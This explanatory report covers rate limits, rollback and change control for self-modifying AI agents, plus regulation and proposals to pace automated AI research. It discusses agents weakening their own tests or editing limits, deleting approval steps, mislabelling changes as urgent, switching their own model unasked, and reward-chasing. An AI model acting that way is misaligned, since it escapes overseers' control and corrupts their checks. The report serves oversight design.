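Tallam's layers leave out tools and control code, where one would expect changes to be easier to undo. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small simulated harness. For each of 600 tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote one edit and a way to undo it. An edit counted as an improvement if it had the effect the task required. Of the 478 improvements, 197 failed the recovery check.

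The check works as follows:

1. Before the edit, a program records the old values that the undo will need.
2. The system applies the edit.
3. A second program uses the record to undo it.
4. The checker compares the harness with its state before the edit, including the parts that the edit should not have touched.

The checker repeats this from 50 starting states. The undo has to work in all ten states that the developers use for diagnosis, and in at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups, one of which contains unfamiliar structures. The starting states vary because an undo can work in one state by luck. If an edit raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, an undo that always writes "30" works only where the limit was 30 before. Where no limit existed, the undo has to delete the setting.

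How often edits passed depended heavily on what they changed:

| What the edit changed | Improvements | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Listeners, which run code when an event occurs | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| Tools | 85 | 38 | 47 |
| Files and network connections | 61 | 26 | 35 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| Middleware, a chain of filters for every request | 76 | 1 | 75 |

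Removing a filter from a chain is difficult because their order matters, so undoing the change means restoring every other filter to its old position.

Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed undo, without changing the edit. For 48 of the failures, the original undo commands were enough. Another 143 needed more commands, for example to restore the order of a chain. For the last six, the program that sorted the failures found no working undo.

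| Help for the model | Repaired of the 48 | Repaired of the 143 | Repaired of all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An exact account of what was still wrong | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| The type of fault and more undo commands | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| An exact account and more undo commands | 34 | 133 | 167 |

Asking the model to try again did not help unless it had the right commands or precise information about the fault. Giving it both worked slightly worse than giving it the commands alone, but this did not happen with a second model, so it may be specific to the first.

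A much simpler method did better still. In a further test with 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues made one change, then a second valid change, and tried to undo only the first:

| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0% | 0% |
| Restore only the values the first change touched | 100% | 53% |
| Run the undo that the model wrote | 81% | 44% |

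Restoring the whole harness always failed because it also erased the second change. That is acceptable in an emergency, as with GPT-4o's flattery, but it erases more good changes as they accumulate. Saving the values that the first change touched, and restoring only those, always worked when the two changes were in different parts of the harness, but failed almost half the time when they were in the same part.

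Reversibility therefore depends on the update interval. Ten more changes follow before the refund shop can judge one, and several of them may edit the same instructions. *EvoUndo* tested only one later change, so it doesn't show how quickly the odds of a successful undo fall with each further change. Its harness was also only about a kilobyte and had no accumulated memory. In a real agent, an undo could restore every setting and still leave the notes the agent wrote after the change.

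### Choosing a version to return to

A full rollback also requires knowing which earlier version was good. Shao and colleagues recommend marking versions that have passed safety tests and testing the rollback procedure before it is needed. The safety tests have to stay outside the agent's control. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can miss a gradual decline even with a record of every committed update, because the criterion for accepting updates may also have changed. If the refund agent has revised how it scores old conversations, its highest-scoring version may be one that approves refunds it should refuse.

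Restoring the right version of the system doesn't take back a refund or an email it has already sent. Both *EvoUndo* and the memory repair by Wang, Yu and colleagues exclude such effects. A company can only compensate for them, perhaps by writing to customers or absorbing the loss. The only way to reduce that part of the damage is to let a change reach fewer customers until its result is known.

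## Ways to limit how often an agent changes itself

A *rate limit* is any rule that caps how often, or how much, a system may change itself in a given period. Each kind of limit treats some of the faults of a fast loop and leaves others alone. The online shop could apply seven kinds to its refund agent:

| Limit | Example | What it treats | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | One change on the first of each month | Delay and overlap | A fix found on the 2nd waits four weeks |
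| Cooldown | No change for 30 days after the last one | Delay and overlap | A trivial change blocks an important one |
| Quota | At most three changes a quarter | The total number of errors | All three can still overlap |
| Size cap | At most ten changed lines | Overcorrection and large single errors | Some repairs need more than ten lines |
| Minimum evidence | 3,800 conversations with known results | Noise | Small deployments wait a long time |
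| Approval queue | A person reads every change first | Harm that nobody can undo | Staff time |
| Failure budget | No more changes after 60 extra failures in a month | Accumulated harm from any cause | It acts late and can block repairs |

A schedule allows changes on fixed dates, while a cooldown sets a minimum wait after each change, similar to what control engineers call dwell time. Suppose the agent last changed on 1 May and a supplier alters its order format on 2 June. A 30-day cooldown allows a fix immediately, while a schedule that allows changes on the first of each month delays it until 1 July. Under either limit, the effects of successive changes can overlap unless the wait between changes is at least as long as the delay before a change's outcomes appear.

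The schedule also has to leave time for producing and testing a change. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights overnight. In one night, it wrote many edits and kept one after a confirmation run on 256 reserved tasks. This took 7.7 hours on the one graphics processor that also runs the agent, so it could update at most three times a day even if it did nothing else.

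A quota can cap the number of candidate changes an agent tests as well as the number it commits. Capping tests also reduces the chance that the agent commits a worthless change because of noise. If each worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 14% when the agent tests three and 92% when it tests fifty.

A minimum-evidence rule has to count only conversations since the agent's last change. If the shop requires only "the latest 3,800 conversations", the agent can still change every night, each time using conversations that earlier versions handled. In SEAGym, Zheng and colleagues avoid confusing the amount of evidence with how often the agent changes by making the evidence per update, the number of updates and the timing of tests separate settings.

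An approval queue limits changes to the number its reviewers can check. At half an hour per change, reviewing nightly changes takes about 180 hours a year, and reviewing monthly ones takes six. A reviewer can spot an instruction that would give refunds to anyone who asks, but can't tell by reading whether an edit will lower the failure rate from 6% to 5%, so approval does little to filter out changes that only seemed to help because of noise.

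### Caps on the size of a change

Several systems cap the size of each update, usually by analogy with the step size in neural network training. In *SkillOpt*, a separate model collects proposed edits to a written skill, ranks them by expected usefulness and applies only the top few. By default, the number allowed shrinks over time. One part of the skill document is reserved for lessons the system draws at the end of each pass through the training tasks, and ordinary edits can't overwrite it.

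Each candidate edit must also raise a validation score to be accepted, and very few do. The finished skills the paper examines each came from one to four accepted edits. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 23.5 points higher across six benchmarks with such skills than without them. A handful of changes may therefore capture most of what an agent can learn about a fixed kind of task, at least when it starts with no instructions.

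*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* caps the number of lines an agent may add to its own code. Over five rounds, each with 60 new tasks, the cap falls from 500 lines to 441, 300, 159 and 100. In early runs without a cap, the agent accumulated rules that each fitted only one task, and it was still making large edits in the last rounds. Those runs were exploratory, so they are weak evidence that the cap helps.

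When the agent moved to a new kind of task, the cap rose to 200 lines before falling again. A deployed agent also needs a cap that can rise, because one that suits small refinements will be too tight when conditions change. *SkillAdam* (2026) adjusts its cap automatically, using a measure of volatility.

### A credit-screening agent with several limits

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated an agent that screens cases for a lender. The agent flags a case if a person who owns at least 25% of a company is named in sources such as certain lists or bad press. Partway through, a regulator reinterprets the rule, and the agent begins to flag too many cases. Depending on the run, the regulator raises the ownership threshold, stops counting some kinds of name match, or applies the threshold to a stake held through a chain of companies.

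The agent may change its harness but not its weights, and it does so under several limits:

1. It waits for 500 cases and sorts the visible errors into groups.
2. For each of the three largest groups, it tries at most three edits, each of which alters one number or one clause.
3. If a group goes three windows of 500 cases without an accepted edit, the agent may replace the whole check with another from a fixed library, trying at most six candidates.
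4. Every candidate must pass an admission gate. On stored cases, it has to reduce the relevant kind of error by more than chance would explain, and it may spoil at most 0.5% of the answers that were already right.

Akhtyamov compared this agent with one that accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest window. Each went through 90 runs:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
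| Candidates tested | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on other stored cases | 0 | 309 |
| Most changes in one run | 4 | 13 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

In the simulation, people review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so most of the cases the agent wrongly clears go unnoticed. The agent without the gate learned to flag too few cases. In one set of ten runs, its false alarms fell to 2%, as they should have, but it missed 80% of the cases it should have flagged.

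Both agents had the same windows, the same small edits and the same quota of candidates, so these limits did not prevent the harm. The limits were also loose, since they allowed 21 small edits over the roughly seven windows of adaptation, more than the agent ever made. A slower schedule would have reduced the number of harmful changes, but the agent would still have selected for them.

The small-edit limit delayed or prevented recovery when the regulator's change affected chains of companies, because no single small edit could express the new rule. An agent restricted to small edits tested 1,890 candidates and admitted none. The full agent recovered by replacing the check, but only after its small edits had failed for three windows. In the middle-difficulty version, it made 228 more errors than an agent that had the correct rule from the start, while an agent that could only make replacements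 made 156 more. But the replacement-only agent could not recover from either of the other two kinds of change.

The gate also blocked good changes. In the hardest version, the correct replacement altered so many answers that the simulation's random errors made more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Five of ten runs never recovered. Raising the tolerance to 1% let all ten recover without letting any harmful changes through.

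The gate works only if someone first writes the new rule as a program that relabels the stored cases, so the agent can't adapt until a person has done this. With the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 instances of the correct one.

Akhtyamov used no language model. A fixed program served as the agent, a random search proposed the edits, and the library contained the right replacement. The absence of harmful admissions is also weak evidence, because the audit used the other half of the same history, labeled by the same rule. The contrast between the two agents is much more informative.

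### Slower changes for riskier parts

A company can also set different limits for different parts of an agent. *PACE: Two-Timescale Self-Evolution* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which is unrelated to ZayxShawn's commit test of the same acronym. A small language model edits its own prompt as long as each round raises its validation score by more than one percentage point. Once the gains stall, it may edit its control code, which determines, for example, how it extracts answers or when it retries. It commits a code edit only if the validation score rises by more than two points, and then returns to editing the prompt.

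With the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, were:

| What the agent may change | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% | 69.7% |
| Prompt only | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| Control code only | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| Both, with code edits from the second round | 88.4% | 72.5% |
| Both, with code edits after prompt gains stall | 88.9% | 76.1% |
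| The same, but accepting every code edit | 88.3% | 72.3% |

Postponing the code edits raised the score on IFEval by 3.6 points but on MMLU by only half a point, and the two-point requirement also helped more on IFEval than on MMLU. The delay lets the agent test its code edits with a prompt that has already stabilized, so it is less likely to rewrite code to fix a problem with the prompt's wording.

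Code edits are still common in this system. Over 24 runs, the two smaller models committed 187 of the 306 code edits they proposed, about eight per run, although no run lasted more than 20 steps. The benefit seems to come more from the order of the edits and from testing them than from making few of them. Some of the gain also comes from extra computation, since the revised agents used 3.6 times as many tokens per question on MMLU and 5.1 times as many on IFEval.

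### An interval for the refund agent

The shop can calculate an interval for its agent from the outcome lag, the traffic and the harm it can't undo. At present 6% of the shop's 200 daily conversations fail, and the shop can randomly assign half its customers to the candidate. The sample-size rule from the discussion of attribution gives the number of conversations it needs. To this it adds seven days for the last results and two days to decide, test and deploy:

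| Improvement to detect | Conversations | Days to collect them | Update interval | Changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 3% | 1,500 | 8 | 17 days | 21 |
| 6% to 4% | 3,800 | 19 | 28 days | 13 |
| 6% to 5% | 16,600 | 83 | 92 days | 4 |

The 28-day interval is a reasonable compromise. Few edits will halve the failure rate, so with a 17-day interval the shop would reject most of the useful ones. Four attempts a year are too few to develop good instructions. With ten times the traffic, the shop could collect 3,800 conversations in two days and shorten the interval to 11 days. Even more traffic would shorten it by at most another day or two.

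Refunds are hard to take back, so the shop first gives the candidate to 10% of its customers for two days, or 40 conversations. If the edit breaks one conversation in ten, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the 40 will break. The main comparison then runs for 19 days, after which everyone goes back to the incumbent until the last results arrive. The interval is now 2 + 19 + 7 + 2 = 30 days, or one change a month, and the overlap is zero.

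Suppose a bad edit causes a needless €25 refund in one conversation in fifty. The candidate handles 1,940 conversations, so the shop loses about €970. If it released the edit to everyone for the whole 30 days, it would lose €3,000. If even the smaller loss is too much, the shop could keep the candidate at 10% of customers throughout. It would then lose about €550, but comparing groups of unequal size takes more data, so it would need about 10,600 conversations and an interval of 64 days.

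The agent may still draft an edit every night. At the end of the month, the shop replays old conversations with all thirty drafts and runs only the best one in the live comparison. Luck probably inflates the winner's replay score, but the live results are independent of that score. If every draft were worthless, each month's winner would have a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better in the live comparison, which would lead to about 0.3 false commits a year. Under the rule that accepts ties on 40 test tasks, a nightly agent would make about 200.

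The drawback is slow improvement. If one candidate in four really lowers failures by two points, the shop will find about two such improvements in the first year.

Three further rules complete the design:

- A person reads each candidate before any customer sees it, which takes about six hours a year.
- The shop expects 360 failures among a month's 6,000 conversations. If there are more than 420, it freezes all further changes except rollbacks and repairs that a person has approved. Chance alone would produce so many in less than one month in a thousand.
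- If something clearly breaks, such as the reading of a supplier's new order format, a repair can go live at once for both groups of customers. The comparison between them can continue, and tool errors show within minutes whether the repair worked.

### Letting the agent decide

Lin and colleagues oppose fixed update schedules. They argue that the agent should decide which failures matter, distinguish lasting faults from passing ones, and choose whether to update. A fixed schedule wastes effort when nothing is wrong and delays repairs when something is. For example, if a renamed field makes an agent fail on every log file, waiting until the end of the month to fix it is wasteful.

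The experiment doesn't test this argument. The agent learned from batches of ten tasks throughout, and no comparison changed who chose the timing. The comparisons instead removed other parts of the process one at a time, and removing the verification of updates did the most damage. This supports an acceptance test for updates much more than it supports letting the agent choose when to update.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closer to a test. Six language models each started with an empty standing prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations with a copy of themselves, and either committed it or declared themselves finished. Each model had nine runs, three with no assigned goal, three with an instruction to become happier and three with an instruction to become better. Most runs were capped at 20 versions.

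Stroganov then audited some of the changes from the runs with an instruction to improve. The same model answered a test question under the old prompt and the new one, and judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places:

| Model | Runs it chose to end, of 9 | Of the 3 runs told to improve | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
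|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt without any detectable effect on its answers. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit, and it was still going at version 101. GPT-5.1's rewrites more often made its answers worse. The two Claude models seem to have stopped at about the right time, since most of their gains came from the first prompt and their six later changes brought no clear benefit.

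The instructions also affected how often the models chose to stop. They ended 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, but only seven when told to improve. Companies that deploy a self-modifying agent will normally give it the second instruction.

None of the models had a sound basis for its decision. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and justifications and found none that mentioned that a test result might be due to luck, and no model repeated a test to check.

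The evidence has limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may judge their own changes better. Each model had only three runs per instruction, and the model itself was the judge in the audit. Stroganov discloses that Claude, the family that did best, helped write the paper. The models received no feedback from real users, and conditions never changed, so the study tests whether a model stops making changes when it should, but not whether it would detect a need to start again.

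Even so, the choice of model made an enormous difference, so a company shouldn't assume that its agent will choose sensible times to change itself. It can let the agent decide when to propose a change and use an outside rule to determine whether to commit it. Yin and colleagues similarly use a stopping rule outside the agent to determine when the process ends.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises against any changes at runtime. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that developers collect feedback, evaluate the agent periodically, test new prompts offline and release the best one gradually. It warns that noisy feedback can make an agent worse and that a bad automatic update can reach every running copy. This vendor guidance cites no data for the claim and recommends AWS's own evaluation product. The advice is sound, but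 it sets no interval, and a gradual release protects customers only if each stage lasts long enough for results to arrive.

### How limits fail

A limit on the number of changes encourages larger ones, such as a month's edits bundled together. Limiting the size of each change helps only if size is measured accurately. *DUET* (2026), which improves both an agent that solves tasks and an agent that grades the answers, caps each update at two to four edits. For prompts, it counts any unbroken block of changed text as one edit, so replacing an entire prompt would count as one. If a revision exceeds the cap, DUET sends it back once for trimming but requires only that the new version have no more edits than the old one, so it can still exceed the cap.

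The shop could cap the effect of a change instead of its length. It could replay 500 old conversations and send the change to a person if more than 25 of them end differently. This would catch a short edit with a large effect, but the shop first has to measure how many conversations end differently with no change. Akhtyamov's gate blocked the correct repair because its tolerance didn't allow for this variation.

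An agent can also change itself in ways that the limit doesn't cover. The line budget in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* doesn't count deleted lines or the agent's notes to its later versions. Under such a rule, an agent could delete an approval step without using any of its budget. An agent whose instructions are frozen can still write memories that have the same effect as new instructions. An agent may even be able to change which weights it runs on. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a 2026 test in which an agent replaced its own model without being asked.

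The refund shop should therefore count every lasting change that can affect more than one customer, whichever file it is in. Notes about a single customer can stay exempt if the agent loads them only for that customer. To detect uncounted changes, the shop can compute a digital fingerprint of the instructions, tools, code and shared memory before each conversation and compare it with the last approved one. Akhtyamov's system logs such fingerprints for every version of the harness. These fingerprints can't show when an outside provider updates the underlying model.

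Urgent repairs need an exception to the limit, but the exception can become the usual way to make changes. If the agent decides what is urgent, it may label ordinary improvements as urgent. The shop can instead define urgency by a measure the agent doesn't control, such as more than ten failed tool calls in a day, and require a person to approve each use of the exception. If most changes still go through the exception, the normal interval between changes is probably too long for how often the agent's environment changes.

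Finally, the agent may be able to edit the limit. In Lin and colleagues' design, the tests that a candidate must pass are among the files the agent may revise, so an agent that keeps failing a test could weaken it. A limit written in the agent's instructions, such as one change a month, is even weaker because the agent can rewrite it along with the rest of the instructions.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* gives the agent almost complete freedom over its own code but keeps the checks in an outer program. That program counts the added lines, confirms that the agent has edited nothing outside its harness and runs one complete task before it accepts the new version. The refund shop can also keep its limit outside the agent, in a small deployment service that stores the date of the last change and refuses another within 30 days. The agent can submit new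 versions to the service but must have no permission to alter the service, its clock or its records.

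## Change control in law and in laboratory policy

No product-safety law stops the online shop from changing its refund agent every night. Makers of medical devices and cars have less freedom, because a regulator or an independent assessor approves a particular version of their product before they may sell it. The rules for these products mostly limit what later changes may alter and for what purpose, and none sets a maximum number of changes per month or year. Policies and bills about how fast AI laboratories build new models address the overall pace of progress, and they do not set such a maximum either.

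### Medical devices in the United States

Suppose a company sells software that examines retinal photographs and refers patients with signs of diabetic eye disease to a specialist. It catches 90% of patients with the disease. The company wants the software to retrain itself every month on new photographs that specialists have diagnosed.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Monthly retraining could therefore require monthly applications. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, changes that follow the plan need no further application.

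Under the guidance for AI devices that the FDA finalized in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It also states whether they will happen automatically and whether every copy of the device will receive them or each hospital's copy will change differently.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and release it.
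3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change. It also covers how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

The eye company's plan could cover retraining the software on photographs from the two camera models it already supports, and later adding support for a third. It could not cover adding glaucoma detection, because planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

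The manufacturer proposes how often to update. The guidance recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications, but this limit applies to the kinds of change rather than the number of updates. A plan whose only modification is "retrain on new photographs" could allow 12 updates a year or 365.

The test criteria can matter more than the schedule. As with Composer, small losses can add up if tests compare each version only with the previous one. At one percentage point a month, the share would fall from 90% to 78% in a year. If every version must be within one point of the version the FDA authorized, the share can't fall much below 89%, however often the software changes. The impact assessment supports the second approach, since it compares each change with the unmodified device.

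Strict criteria also slow updates down. To measure a 90% detection rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, the company needs about 3,600 patients who have the disease. If the software examines 6,000 people a month and a tenth of them have it, this takes six months. If the plan requires new test cases for each update, the company can therefore make only two updates a year. The cases are also hard to collect, because specialists normally see only the patients the software refers. To find the cases it missed, the company has to pay specialists to read photographs that the software cleared.

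If a retrained version fails its tests, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. The company generally needs a new application to change the plan, so it can't quietly loosen the criteria. Section 515C also prevents a slow decline from one product to the next. Manufacturers bring most new devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier device, and they have to compare the new device with the version of the earlier one that the FDA authorized, before any changes under a plan.

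### The same device in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment under EU device law, as the eye software would. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

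Article 43 adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. So the eye company would again write down its monthly retraining before the first sale:

| Change to the eye software | United States | EU AI Act |
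|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that passes the planned tests | No new application | No new assessment |
| Retraining that fails the planned tests | The company may not release it under the plan | Outside the planned changes, so a new assessment is likely |
| Support for a third camera, as planned | No new application | No new assessment |
| Nightly learning from one hospital's patients, not in the plan | Probably a new application | A new assessment if it affects compliance |
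| Detection of glaucoma | New application | New assessment |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies as well. It requires the independent assessor to approve changes that could affect safety or performance, and it has no general exemption for changes planned in advance. A retrained version could therefore be allowed under the AI Act and still have to wait for the assessor's approval.

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires developers of systems that learn from live use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This applies however often the system is updated. For example, if the eye software wrongly clears many patients with dark retinas, specialists never examine them, and the data for the next retraining will contain too few such cases to correct the error.

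The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products don't apply yet. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start of these rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the eye software may never face the full requirements directly. If a system is already on sale when the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to release early and then change little.

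Planning changes in advance works well for a device that repeats the same kind of update, but much less well for a general agent, which may invent a tool or procedure that nobody had thought of at the first assessment. Its provider could describe the changes broadly enough to cover almost anything, but an assessor could not then test them. For now, few such agents fall under these rules. A refund agent for an online shop, for example, is neither a medical device nor on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

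### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for cars and other road vehicles, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires the manufacturer to have a process for making changes, called a software update management system, which an authority inspects and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record which vehicles will receive it, which software versions they had before and after, and which other systems depend on the changed one. The manufacturer must also establish whether the update affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one.

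These records would make it much easier to trace a fault to an update. The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops partway. It doesn't require an automatic rollback if the update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

A manufacturer with a certified process can release updates as often as it likes if each one goes through that process. But the regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. This definition poorly fits a car that adjusts its own driving software from experience, because the car would receive no package.

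### When AI helps to build the next model

AI laboratories use their current models to develop the next ones, which forms a slower and larger loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. A paper from the research institute RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

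These AI systems write code and run experiments for a separate new model, and staff decide when to release it, whereas the refund agent alters the system that customers are using. A bad edit to the refund agent costs the shop money, but the main danger at a laboratory is that its models gain abilities such as designing viruses or breaking into computer networks before anyone has built defenses or learned to control the models.

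Limiting the number of changes would do little about that danger, because a laboratory that released one model a year could advance as far as one that released twelve. The proposals for laboratories therefore concern the pace at which models become more capable.

### Proposals to limit the pace

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, proposes "speed limits" for AI development. A laboratory would work out how fast it could improve its models while its safety processes still kept up, and commit not to go faster. The note gives no figure for this limit, but it puts the point of danger at AI that could make a laboratory's software progress (improvement that doesn't come from more computing power) three times as fast as in 2020–23. A laboratory that used to take a year to halve the computing power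 needed for a given result would then take four months, and after a year would need only an eighth of the computing power.

Because a threefold acceleration would be so dangerous, Forethought proposes pausing at the first signs of it, unless strong protections are in place. One sign is a doubled pace, defined as three years' worth of progress within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. This test is slow if the acceleration is sudden. Suppose the pace triples overnight. Nine months later, the laboratory has made 27 months' worth of progress. Adding the nine normal months before the jump gives three years' worth in 18 months, so the test would be met nine months after the pace reached the dangerous level. If AI is very likely the cause, Forethought allows a shorter test, a year's worth of progress in six months, which would be met after three months. Forethought recognizes the problem and adds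 a second sign, that AI can do many research tasks by itself.

Slowing down has since gained support inside the industry. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls and described the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a few days earlier that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum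 speed* notes that his essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra.

The letter doesn't define pacing. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, propose a two-part definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. It would then encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research to safety, defense and practical uses of AI. Fist and Khan don't yet recommend slowing down, but they want the government to prepare now because politicians who act in a crisis may choose something much cruder, such as a ban on data centers.

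The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. All three would let the government block dangerous models. That power is like the FDA's first approval of a device, because it can stop a particular model but doesn't limit the rate of progress.

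None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If AI advances at twice its earlier pace, laboratories would make as much progress in those 18 months as they previously made in three years.

### How to measure the pace

A limit on pace requires a way to measure pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the most thorough attempt so far to do this between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If scores rise by ten points a year in one period and twenty in the next, the pace has doubled.

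Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered interviews with about 15 staff members and data on computing power and model training. It concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

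The result depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider with only the public models would have measured a slower pace. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

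Finding the cause is even harder, because Anthropic can't compare its progress with that of an identical company doing the same research without AI, whereas the refund shop can keep a tenth of its customers on an old version and compare. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had sped up their own work by as much as twelvefold. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

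OpenAI has proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is the error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of text, before any further training in how to reason or act. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Pachocki suggested it as a common scale for safety standards and that OpenAI published its own figures. But the scale covers only one stage of training, and two companies can get different figures because they divide text into units differently or test on different data.

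Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

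| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores. These are strong reasons not to rely on pretraining loss alone, but weaker reasons to ignore it, since a sudden fall in loss could still be an early sign of more capable models.

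### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has written a threshold for acceleration into its safety policy. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company can meet it in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires that:

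- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models; and
- it is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

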